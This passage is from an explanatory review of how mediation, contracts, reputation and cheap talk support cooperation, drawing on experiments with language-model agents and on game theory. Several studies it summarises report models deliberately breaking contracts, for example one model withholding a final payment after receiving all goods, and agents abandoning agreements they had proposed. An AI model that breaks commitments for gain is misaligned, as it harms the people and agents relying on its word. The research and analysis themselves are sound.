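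Repetition therefore comes to work as well as mediation and contracts once the weaker players become rare, although it needs neither a trusted third party nor enforceable payments. But this calculation reuses the results of games already played, so no model changes its behaviour. It also begins with several models that can use the rules well. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under every rule, so a population that began with mostly defectors might not reach the same result.

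### Who gains from a contract

One agent can lose heavily even when the average payoff across agents is close to that of full cooperation. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude's average payoff was 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. Three other models averaged more than 1.5, which is what each agent gets from full cooperation before any transfers. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that mostly disappears as selection makes GPT-4o and Qwen rarer.

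Claude's result varied greatly between the three repetitions, so a few bad contracts may account for most of it. But Claude could have refused to sign any of these contracts. In the theory of contracts between perfectly rational agents, the right to refuse guarantees each agent at least what it would get without a contract. Claude's losses show that this protection depends on agents correctly predicting how everyone will play under the contract.

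Across the four games, Claude scored 0.56 under contracts and 0.86 under mediation. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts and 0.85 under mediation. A mediator can't transfer reward, so agents have one less way to profit at another's expense. A designer who wants every agent to benefit might therefore prefer mediation, even though its average score is lower.

### The quality of the proposals

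In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's mediators often failed in both of these games, Qwen's often failed in the traveller's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's often failed in the public goods game.

A stricter test is whether a contract makes cooperation the best action whatever the others do. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts passed, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma, where Qwen's contracts only made cooperation an equilibrium. The trust game was harder. Claude's contracts passed 83% of the time, but the other models' contracts passed only 50% to 67% of the time.

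The size of the fine needed may partly explain this pattern. In the public goods game, a fine of 1 is enough because an agent gains only 0.5 by keeping its money. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 1 leaves agents indifferent, so the smallest whole-number fine that works is 2. In the trust game, the business gains 10 by refusing to share, so the fine has to be at least 11. An agent that based the fine only on the investor's gain from withholding money, which is at most 4, would set it too low.

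One good proposal was often enough, because the agents could recognise it. In most settings, at least one proposal won approval from every agent 70% to 90% of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. When the agents voted for a contract, all of them went on to sign it at even higher rates.

GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that won. Tewolde and colleagues think this explains why contracts did better than mediation in the mixed population but not after selection. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as dominant but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

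### Contracts in the stag hunt

The researchers also tested the rules in a stag hunt, a coordination game where hunting stag together gives each player a payoff of 5 and is already an equilibrium. The agents therefore need only confidence that the others will cooperate, not new incentives.

Contracts raised the average payoff the least of the added rules here, from 3.67 without any added rule to 4.33. Mediation raised it to 4.71 and repetition to 4.79. Reputation, which had come last in the social dilemmas, did best, with averages of 4.89 and 4.96.

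GPT-4o and Qwen account for most of the shortfall under contracts. Both averaged 3.53 with contracts, while under repetition GPT-4o averaged 4.38 and Qwen 4.94. Qwen did just as well with no added rule as it did with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. A contract in this game can help only if the agents write it well, and a badly written one can give them a reason to leave the good equilibrium. A record of past play may be more useful because an agent can use it to predict what its partner is likely to do.

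### The reasons the models gave

Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the models' written reasoning into 15 types of justification, with several allowed per decision. The most common justifications were maximising the agent's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Fairness and social norms rarely appeared. This fits the aim of the added rules, which is to make cooperation worthwhile for agents that maximise only their own points.

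Under repetition and reputation, the models also often discussed trust or how their actions would influence others. Uncertainty about other agents' intentions appeared in 58% of decisions under reputation, much more than under any other rule. For mediation and contracts, the analysis covers only the final choice of action, so it doesn't show why agents proposed or voted for a particular mediator or contract. The reasons a model writes also don't prove what caused its decision.

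In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that "strategic legibility" may explain the ranking. A contract states the new incentives directly, and a mediator reduces the final decision to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to work out what a history implies about future play. The result for the fuller version of reputation supports this idea, but the experiment did not vary how clearly a rule was presented while keeping its incentives the same.

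### How far the ranking applies

The ranking compares particular versions of the rules. Tewolde notes that the proposal and vote may have helped mediation and contracts succeed, while reputation may have done worse because agents had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. A designer could supply that standard, for example by labelling agents as bad only if they defect against partners in good standing.

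The models also don't learn from one game to the next. Under repetition and reputation, they can respond to earlier rounds, but their parameters stay fixed. The scores therefore measure how well a model uses a rule it has just read, and don't show that a learning agent would find the good equilibrium or stay there.

With only three repetitions of each combination, individual results can be unreliable. In the prisoner's dilemma with the fuller version of reputation, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.09 when agents saw three rounds of history, but 1.89 with two rounds and 1.80 with four. There is no obvious strategic reason for three rounds to be so much worse. Averages across models and games are more reliable, though four games are still a small sample.

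Anonymous action labels did not prevent the models from recognising the games either. In one published example, Gemini identified the payoffs as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" before defecting. Tewolde and colleagues judge that the models performed best in that game, and suspect that the reason may be its simplicity or its frequency in training data. However, the models scored higher in the trust game under repetition and both versions of reputation. To propose a contract for an unfamiliar business problem, agents would first have to identify the harmful behaviour without a payoff table.

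Enforcement was perfect, as in the reinforcement learning experiments. An agent couldn't break a contract it had signed, even a bad one, and a mediator couldn't depart from its plan to favour the agent that had proposed it.

### Newer models and similarity scores

Some of the same researchers extended these experiments to test whether several newer, stronger models still need help to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave the same prisoner's dilemma to nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With no added rule, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as in *CoopEval*.

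They then told each model how similar its decisions were to its partner's, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Suppose an agent treats this score, $b$, as the probability that its partner would copy a switch from cooperation to defection. Switching would then earn it

$$b\cdot 1+(1-b)\cdot 3=3-2b,$$

which is less than the 2 it gets from joint cooperation when $b$ is above 1/2. Six of the nine models defected at 0% and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, on the grounds that its choice could not affect its partner's.

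When the similarity scores came from the models' actual answers to test questions, average payoffs ranged from 1.02 to 1.80, depending on the questions and the method of comparison. Kundu and colleagues rank the best version equal to contracts and above mediation, but they seem to compare its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma with *CoopEval*'s averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, contracts averaged 1.84, mediation 1.83 and repetition 1.77, so the best version's 1.80 falls between repetition and mediation.

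A similarity score also lacks the safeguards of a contract or a mediator. It leaves the payoffs unchanged, so defection still earns more whichever action the partner takes. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the prompt said that the score came from random dice rolls or coin tosses. Anyone who can send such a score could therefore get these models to cooperate and then defect against them.

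## Contracts, mediation and complaints in simulated trade between language models

Contracts scored highest in *CoopEval*, where each game had a payoff table and no agent could break a contract it had signed. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested contracts and six other institutions in a simulated market where agents decided what to produce, whom to trade with and whether to deliver. In that market, agents with contracts earned slightly less than agents with no institution.

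### The market

The market has three goods and 18 agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can make only one good, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of the other two. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each of the other goods earns 6 − 2 = 4 in a round, compared with nothing if it doesn't trade.

Each agent barters with 7 to 9 neighbours. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and giving nothing back. A fifth of each agent's stock spoils between rounds, and the program rounds down what is left, so a single leftover unit disappears. Agents can send private messages to neighbours and public messages to everyone, and each sees its full record with past partners.

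The prompt tells every agent to maximise its own total utility and states that agents have no obligation to cooperate. Ng and Shen call these agents "honest" only to distinguish them from "trolls", which are scripted to defect every time. The market has no trolls for the first 50 rounds, then 4 from round 51, 8 from round 101 and 16 from round 151, when they make up nearly half of it. The table shows the average agent's total payoff, excluding trolls.

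| Institution | Main rule | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A mediator carries out a trade if both sides delegate it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see reputation scores and can drop or request neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | An automatic regulator warns, fines and then suspends agents | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | No added rule | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
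| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays the other side 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on each agent's past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim can pay a fee to have a defector fined | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions | An agent can pay 1 to take 3 away from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

With communication alone, agents earned about 6 per round, so they were already trading successfully. The ranking of the institutions was also nearly the same in the first 50 rounds, before any trolls arrived. It therefore can't mainly reflect how well each institution deals with trolls.

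Some of the rules have obvious weaknesses. Every agent, including a newly arrived troll, starts with a reputation score of 1. Each defection reduces the score by a tenth, so a troll has to defect seven times in a row before its score falls below a half. The governance regulator can suspend an agent for three rounds and also acts against agents that produce or trade too little. This regulator gave the most equal payoffs, but agents earned 17% less than under mediation.

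### What happened to the contracts

Agents proposed 4,817 contracts. They rejected 723, let 725 expire without a reply, and signed 3,330 that fell due. The other 39 are unaccounted for. Agents breached 708 (21.3%) of the contracts that fell due and kept 2,622, just over half of those proposed.

The market recorded only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with communication alone. Ng and Shen give three reasons:

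- Agents saw the penalty as a risk, and they could avoid it by trading directly.
- Breaches reduced trust, and agents that had paid a penalty became less willing to sign again.
- Each contract had to be proposed, reviewed, signed and carried out, which gave agents more chances to refuse. Agents that would have cooperated anyway gained nothing from enforcement they would never trigger.

The last reason leaves out that a contract also binds the other side, so an honest agent might want one. Reluctance to sign also can't explain the whole fall in trade, because agents signed more than two thirds of the contracts.

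The number of trades is also a poor measure of how well the market worked. Agents with contracts made about a fifth as many trades as agents with communication alone, but their average payoff was only 7% lower, so each trade must have produced much more value. Most of the gap in payoffs arose in the first 50 rounds. In the last 50, when trolls were most common, agents with contracts earned slightly more. Contracts may therefore have been a burden when partners were reliable but offered modest protection when they were not.

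The size of the penalty may also have mattered. A unit an agent holds back can be worth 3 in another trade, so a penalty of 6 is more than enough to deter an agent from keeping one unit. But if the penalty was the same for every order, an agent could profit by keeping three. The published counts don't show how many breaches involved large orders or trolls.

### Why mediation did better

As in *CoopEval*, agents vote on a design for the mediator, but here they decide for each trade whether to delegate to it. In the prompt's example design, the mediator completes the exchange if both sides delegate and cancels it if only one does, so an agent that delegates either gets what it was promised or keeps its goods. Delegating is free, takes one action and carries no penalty, so an agent gives up only the chance to defect.

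Agents delegated 57.8% of trades, and no agent defected in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest the option to delegate deterred defection. But agents may also have delegated the trades they were worried about and dealt directly with partners they trusted.

The prompt may have helped too. It described delegation as an agent's "strongest tool against defection" and advised using it with partners that had defected before. Ng and Shen don't reproduce the prompt for contracts, so it is unclear whether agents received similar encouragement to sign them.

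### Punishments that cost the punisher

Sanctions came last, which Ng and Shen attribute to free-riding. Suppose a sanction would stop a defector from cheating one of its eight neighbours, chosen at random, out of a unit worth 3. The neighbours would gain 3 in total, but whichever one imposed the sanction would have to pay 1. Each neighbour would expect to gain only 3/8, so each does best to leave the sanction to another.

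Complaints avoid this problem by compensating the victim. Filing one costs 1. If the public record of trades confirms the defection, the defector pays 5 and the victim receives 3. If it doesn't, the agent that complained pays a further 2. An agent that expects to win with probability $p$ therefore gains

$$3p-1-2(1-p)=5p-3,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 60%. A genuine victim should be almost certain to win, and would then gain 2. However, Ng and Shen report that the filing fee and the penalty for false complaints deterred agents, so defectors rarely faced a complaint. If so, the agents were too cautious. The designer could have reduced their doubts by letting them check the record before paying, or by refunding the fee for valid complaints.

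But reluctance to punish doesn't explain why these two markets did so much worse than the one with communication alone, because an institution that nobody uses should make little difference. Even in the first 50 rounds, when there were no trolls to punish, agents earned only 206 with complaints and 189 with sanctions, compared with 318 without either.

Agents may have used sanctions and complaints more than this explanation implies. Each unit spent on sanctions reduces the total payoff by 4, and each complaint reduces it by 3, whether or not it succeeds. Agents may also have traded less because they feared punishment, or the two runs may simply have gone badly. Without counts of the sanctions and complaints, there is no way to tell.

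### Contracts that nobody enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) studies contracts with no outside penalty for breach. In its simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over 11 weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, some orders arrive incomplete and some stock spoils, and only the caterer sees these problems.

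To assess a contract, a language model translates it into prices, quantities, payment dates and any clauses about shortfalls. A program then calculates each side's expected payoff if each complies for as long as the other does. The contract is worth signing if an agent's expected payoff is at least what it would have without a deal, which is 200 dollars for the customer and nothing for the caterer. The best contract to offer is the one that gives the proposer the most, provided that the other side also gets at least its no-deal amount and the contract has at least a 95% chance of being fulfilled.

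Whether an agent gains by breaking a contract depends on what the other side can still withhold. In one test contract, the customer agrees to pay 180 dollars for food it values at 350, with the last 6 dollars due after the final delivery. If the customer keeps the 6 dollars, its gain rises from 170 to 176 dollars, and the caterer can no longer respond by withholding food.

Future business could change this, as it does for grim-trigger agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let $R$ be an agent's gain when both comply, $T$ its gain when it alone breaks the contract, and $P$ its gain when both do. Complying is worthwhile when the agent values the next contract at a fraction $\delta$ of the present one, where

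$$\delta\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

If a breach would end all future trade and nothing else goes wrong, the threshold for this customer is 6/176, or about 3%, so even a small prospect of further business would be enough to make the customer pay.

Three models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, negotiated 162 times and reached 159 agreements. About 15% of these left at least one side worse off, on average, than having no deal, and 23% fell short of the 95% standard. In the environment with high uncertainty and low-value food, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple negotiating program that gradually lowered its demands did better. The models included clauses for shortfalls only when prompted, and these clauses did little to make contracts more reliable.

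Sajja and Zimmermann generated 180 contracts and ran 4,860 games with scripted partners to test performance separately from negotiation. The table shows the results against a partner that complies until it sees a breach. In the last row, the same scripted strategy replaces the language model.

| Agent | Customer broke first | Customer's payoff | Caterer broke first | Caterer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
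| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 347 | 42% | 54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 356 | 16% | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 366 | 29% | 55 |
| Scripted complier | 0% | 344 | 3% | 49 |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the food. The models broke contracts just as often when the terms were easier to meet. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 94% of customer breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of caterer breaches.

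Telling the models not to break a contract first, or telling them that they would deal with each other again, reduced breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games but also reduced the models' payoffs. With both instructions, the models earned much less as caterers than the scripted complier did.

### A price for leaving

Breaking a contract can raise total value. Sandholm and Lesser's *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* proposed levelled commitment contracts, which either side can leave by paying the other a price fixed in advance. The higher the price, the closer the contract is to fully binding. The parties don't have to list every event that might justify leaving or prove that one has happened.

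Suppose a caterer can serve only one customer. The meal costs it 4 to make, the customer values it at 10, and they agree on a price of 7, so each gains 3. There is a 25% chance that another buyer will later offer 15. If the contract is fully binding, the total gain is always 6.

Now suppose either side can leave the contract by paying the other 5. If the better offer arrives, the caterer takes it and gains 15 − 4 − 5 = 6, while the first customer receives 5 instead of 3. On average, the caterer gains 3.75 and the customer 3.5, which raises the total from 6 to 7.25. Any exit price between 3 and 8 would leave both better off when the offer arrives.

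If the exit price were 1 and the rival offer only 9, the caterer would still leave, because it would gain 4. But the customer would get only 1, and the total would fall to 5. The exit price has to make the caterer take account of the customer's loss.

Agents may also stay in a contract for strategic reasons. Suppose the caterer receives the offer of 15 and the customer finds the same meal elsewhere for 1. With an exit price of 5, both would gain by leaving, but each would gain more if the other left first and paid. If both wait for the other to leave, they keep a contract worth 6 in total instead of getting 20. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) shows that allowing exit can still increase both sides' expected payoffs, and can make possible some deals that neither side would accept if they were fully binding.

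An agent in the marketplace can in effect leave a contract by paying the penalty of 6, so some of the 708 breaches could in principle have been useful. But every agent there values a needed unit at 3, so there is little reason to move goods from one buyer to another. In ContractSim, an agent that leaves a contract loses only what the other side can still withhold. One Claude caterer stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, and it did not have to pay for the customer's loss.

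### Why contracts did better in small games

In *CoopEval*, the agents chose one contract for the whole game from several proposals, and the transfers it specified happened automatically. In the marketplace, each contract covered a single deal between two agents, who could also trade without one. The traders also had less to gain from contracts than the models in *CoopEval*, because they already cooperated with partners they knew. In ContractSim, a contract didn't change payoffs directly.

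The greater complexity of trade is probably not the whole explanation. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board where each step costs a chip of a particular colour. The agents could promise to pay for each other's steps but broke about a third of these promises. When a program turned their agreement into a list of squares and made the payments automatically, the average joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Agents accepted 86% of the contracts across all the types tested.

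Wyse and colleagues also left some agreements in ordinary language, and a judge model decided at each move whether the contract covered it. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both agents reached the goal 46% of the time with these contracts, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the automatic version. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but agents with the ordinary-language version made fewer of the extra deals they still needed and often gave the contract as a reason for not trading.

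These comparisons don't isolate the cause of the marketplace result. A more direct test would keep the same market and make delivery automatic once both sides had signed.

### How far to trust the simulations

Ng and Shen ran the simulation only once for each institution, with a new random network of neighbours each time. Single runs don't show how much the results vary by chance, but mediation's 29% lead over communication alone is more likely to be replicated than the 7% gap between communication and contracts.

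The marketplace also used only one model. In ContractSim, the customer broke the contract first in 27% to 90% of games, depending on the model, so another model might have produced a different ranking of institutions. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, but paired each with a copy of itself and usually ran each board once.

Sajja and Zimmermann repeated each negotiation three times and found similar behaviour when they changed the story from catering to hotel cleaning or AI hosting. This makes it less likely that the breaches depended on the story, but the underlying game was the same, and the main performance tests used a single random seed for prices and losses. Adding one instruction had a large effect, which is another reason to be cautious about the marketplace results, since the prompt there told agents to disregard fairness and the group's welfare.

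## Messages agents send each other before they act

Nobody enforced the contracts in ContractSim. A designer can also do without contracts and let agents exchange messages before they act. These messages are called cheap talk if they are non-binding and don't directly affect payoffs. To allow cheap talk, a designer needs no budget, no means of enforcement and no knowledge of the payoffs.

But a message matters only if another agent responds to it. Suppose the column agent in the investment game stays out whatever the row agent says. The row agent then has no reason to choose one message over another, so its messages carry no information and the column agent loses nothing by ignoring them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that one always exists, so a free channel alone can't turn partial implementation into unique implementation.

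Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Agents that learn from scratch can't do this at first, because their messages have no usual meaning yet.

### How much agents can say when their interests differ

Suppose one agent, the sender, knows the best size for a project, $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A second agent, the listener, chooses the size $y$ and wants it to be as close to $\theta$ as possible, so its loss is $(y-\theta)^2$. The sender would like the project to be slightly larger, at $\theta+b$, so its loss is $(y-\theta-b)^2$.

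If the sender wants a size that is $b = 0.1$ above the best one, and the listener believes exact reports, the sender will always add 0.1. If the listener subtracts 0.1 to correct for this, the sender will add 0.2, and so on, so exact reports can't be credible. A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the sender says only whether the best size is below or above 0.3, and the listener chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender that knows the best size is 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does better by telling the truth than by exaggerating.

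Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in 1982 that every equilibrium of this model divides the possible sizes into ranges in this way. The largest possible number of ranges is the largest whole number $N$ that satisfies

$$2bN(N-1)<1.$$

Garrido-Merchán calculates that a difference of 0.05 allows three ranges, 0.1 allows two, and 0.25 or more allows only one, which is babbling: the messages carry no information. The formula doesn't include the size of the channel, so a designer can't get finer information out of agents with conflicting rewards by giving them more symbols to send. She would have to bring their rewards closer together, deduct reward for sending messages, or have the sender commit in advance to what it will reveal.

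### "I will invest"

In the investment game, the agents have only their intentions to report. Suppose the row agent can say "I will invest" before both agents choose. If the column agent believes this, it invests, and the row agent then does best by investing too, because it gets 2 instead of 0. An agent that plans to stay out gets 0 whatever the other does, so it gains nothing by lying.

Now suppose that an agent that stays out gains 1 if the other invests, perhaps because it can copy some of the results.

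| | Invest | Don't invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Don't invest** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Joint investment is still the best equilibrium for both agents. But the row agent now wants the column agent to invest even if the row agent doesn't plan to, so it would say "I will invest" either way. Robert Aumann argued in 1990, using a game with the same structure, that the receiver learns nothing from such a message about what the sender will do.

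Suppose the column agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the row agent has already decided to invest. In the original game, a row agent that is staying out gets the same payoff whichever message it sends. If it picks one at random, the message "I will invest" raises the column agent's belief to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 46%. This is above the one-third threshold, so the column agent invests. In the changed game, every row agent sends that message, so the belief stays at 30%. The threshold has also risen to one-half, so the column agent stays out.

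Joseph Farrell replied that this reasoning assumes the sender decides before it speaks. If the sender decides afterwards and expects the column agent to believe the message, it does best to invest, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and this makes the message true. The outcome in which the column agent distrusts the message and the sender stays out is equally consistent.

Later theory gives some support to the more hopeful case. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports Blume's result that one player's messages can work in a stable outcome if the sender's preferred equilibrium is not risk-dominated. The changed investment game only just meets this condition. Hurkens found that the sender must get its preferred outcome if messages carry a cost, however small, and Charness suggests that a slight dislike of lying could have the same effect. However, Aumann's argument persuaded John Harsanyi,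 who had helped develop the theory of equilibrium selection, to stop using payoff dominance to choose between equilibria.

Charness tested the question with students in Barcelona, using three versions of Aumann's game. Depending on the version, a player had to be 67% to 88% sure that the other would cooperate before the risky action was worthwhile. Pairs reached the best outcome in 13% to 21% of rounds without messages, and in 84% to 88% when one player first sent a message saying what they intended to do. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, behaviour was more like play without messages, as Farrell had expected.

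A wish to keep their word does not fully explain the students' choices. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message, 79% of senders said they would cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who said so did.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. Both players sent messages. By Charness's account, 81% of the messages announced the better action, but players took it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. In a game where a player who chose the safe action didn't care what the other did, as in the original investment game, players took the better action 77% of the time. Aumann's change to the payoffs therefore weakens trust, though Charness's results show that trust can survive the change.

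The number of senders doesn't easily explain why the two experiments differ so much. In an earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, with payoffs like those of the original investment game, players reached the best outcome 90% of the time when both sent messages, but only 53% of the time when one did.

If agents might not believe each other's messages, a designer could show each agent what its partners did before. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports that observing past actions works better than talk when a game gives people reason to distrust what others say. This fits the strong results for reputation in *CoopEval*'s stag hunt.

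### Messages that cost more for liars

An agent can also get others to believe it by doing something that would not be worthwhile for a liar. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a firm wants to give a demanding job to an able worker and an easy job to a less able one. Either worker would get 2 from the demanding job, while the easy job is worth 0 to the able worker and 1 to the less able one. Both prefer the demanding job and would claim to be able, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

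Suppose the firm can see whether a worker has completed a difficult course. The effort of taking it lowers an able worker's payoff by 0.5 and a less able worker's by 1.5. A less able worker gets at most 0.5 with the course and at least 1 without it, so only an able worker would take it. The firm can therefore safely give the demanding job to anyone who has completed the course, and the able worker gets 1.5 instead of 0. Michael Spence studied this kind of costly signal in the 1970s.

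Here only the informative outcome remains, which free messages could never guarantee. But the able worker has to give up 0.5 to prove ability, because the less able worker would otherwise lie about it. Artificial agents could instead give up scarce bandwidth or a turn they could have used to act. If every type has to give up the same amount, the signal separates them only if some types gain more than others from being believed.

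### Why learning agents leave a channel unused

Learning agents may fail to communicate even when they have no reason to lie. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a sender sees whether the world is in state A or B, each equally likely, and a receiver must choose the matching action. Both earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They average 0.5 if the receiver guesses, but could earn 1 every time if the sender had two symbols to choose from.

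Suppose the sender follows a particular code with probability $p$ and the receiver follows it with probability $q$. Their chance of success is

$$\tfrac12+2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

If the receiver ignores the symbols, $q$ is 1/2 and the sender's choices have no effect. Likewise, the receiver gains nothing by listening to a sender that picks symbols at random. Untrained agents start close to this point. If both follow the code 55% of the time, they succeed in 50.5% of attempts, and even if the sender then followed it perfectly, they would succeed in only 55%. Such a small gain is easy to miss among the random results of early training.

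The agents also have to settle on the same code. Swapping the meanings of the two symbols gives another code that works just as well, so agents trained in separate pairs may not understand each other.

Some researchers give agents a bonus reward for messages that influence what others do. Garrido-Merchán notes that this doesn't remove the babbling equilibrium, because if the listener ignores every message, no message has any influence and the sender gets no bonus.

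### Learning where to talk and then what to say

*Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) studies an even harder case, where agents first have to find the channel. A sender and a receiver start in separate rooms. The receiver can leave by one of two exits, and only the sender knows which is correct. The sender can hint "up" or "down", but the hint arrives only if both agents are standing in working phone booths. They share a reward of 1 for the correct exit and −0.5 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0.25 on average.

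An agent that enters a booth by chance gets no reward for it, and a hint brings no reward until the receiver has learned what it means. The method therefore trains the agents in two stages.

In the first stage, the sender earns a bonus for being where its actions can change what the receiver observes. The bonus depends on the mutual information between the sender's action $a$ and the receiver's observation $o$, which measures how much the observation reveals about the action:

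$$I(A;O)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a\mid o)-\log p(a)\big].$$

This is zero away from the booths. A second term in the training objective makes the sender favour hints over other actions once it reaches a booth. To keep the agents from forming a code too early, training uses off-belief learning, in which each agent interprets the others' past actions as if they had been random. The sender should then reach the booth with no preference between the two hints.

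In the second stage, the agents learn a code. During training, the sender transmits a continuous number instead of a fixed symbol, so the method can trace the receiver's error back through the message and calculate how the sender should change it. After training, the agents use only discrete hints.

The sender learned to reach the booth in the fewest possible steps, and the pair received significantly more reward than they would have by guessing. Agents trained with the standard methods never found the booth within the time limit and ended up guessing. One of these methods rewarded the sender for influencing the receiver's actions. The new bonus avoids that method's difficulty because a hint only has to be visible to the receiver, which needn't respond to it yet.

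Removing either the bonus or the traced errors brought the agents back to guessing, and replacing off-belief learning with ordinary Q-learning made them perform much worse. In a maze with several booths, the bonus led the sender to choose a reliable booth over a closer one that lost half its messages. A simpler bonus for reaching any working booth did not have this effect.

The method needs a simulator to calculate the bonus, and the researchers had to find by trial and error when to switch stages. Like the contract training described earlier, it suits a designer who controls how the agents learn. The agents also shared a reward, so they had no reason to mislead each other.

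### Negotiation between agents that invent their own language

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, compared agents that share a reward with agents that don't. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each knew only its own value for each type of item. They took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. In some versions the agents could see each other's proposals. In others the proposals were hidden, and an agent had at most a string of symbols with no preset meaning to help it decide whether to accept.

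The table shows their combined reward as a fraction of the maximum. Prosocial agents each received the sum of both rewards.

| Agents | No channel | Free symbols | Free symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Self-interested agents gained nothing from free symbols and mostly repeated a single one. They did better when they could see proposals, which bound the agent that made them. Prosocial agents did best with free symbols alone. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, so a program that read their messages could predict the second agent's private values 81% of the time, against 20% by chance, but could hardly predict the first agent's.

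According to Cao and colleagues, the self-interested agents failed to communicate because their interests conflicted. But in Crawford and Sobel's model, communication is impossible only when interests are far enough apart, so the agents may also have failed to find a vague code that would have been worth using. They also had no memory of earlier games, so neither could punish the other for lying.

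### Language models that talk and then forget

Language models already share a language, so they don't need to invent a code. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tests whether this is enough for them to coordinate. Over four rounds, two agents buy resources such as wood and stone from a common pool to complete private projects. Each can send up to five messages before both choose their purchases at the same time. If together they ask for more of any resource than the pool contains, neither gets anything.

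The researchers varied how far the agents' goals conflicted. In the most competitive condition, the best joint reward was only about half the sum of what each agent could have earned with the pool to itself. The table shows average results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

| Goals | Joint reward, share of maximum: no talk | With talk | Rounds within supply: no talk | With talk |
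|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most competitive | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| Mixed | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| Fully compatible | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

In the most competitive condition, letting the agents talk also raised the share of rounds with the best possible joint result from 7.5% to 33.0%. The tests without talk covered only four games for each model and setting, but the gains were large and appeared in every condition.

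Even with talk, the agents missed the best result in two thirds of the most competitive rounds. The researchers had kept only problems that every model could solve alone when it had all the information, so the difficulty lay in working together:

- **Broken agreements.** Agents often agreed on a division and then bought something else. A language model that classified the conversations found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the rounds where the agents exceeded the supply. Some agents worked out their purchases from scratch and seemed to forget their own proposal, while others switched to a plan that would have paid them more.
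- **Sticking with a poor plan.** When a division was workable but could have been better, the pair repeated it unchanged 29.2% of the time. They rarely took turns at getting the larger reward.
- **Equal splits.** The agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of these rounds fell short of the best result.

More information solved only part of the problem. When Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models each other's projects before they talked, the share of rounds over the supply limit fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. But the models reached the best result no more often than before, repeated poor plans about twice as often, and broke agreements almost as often.

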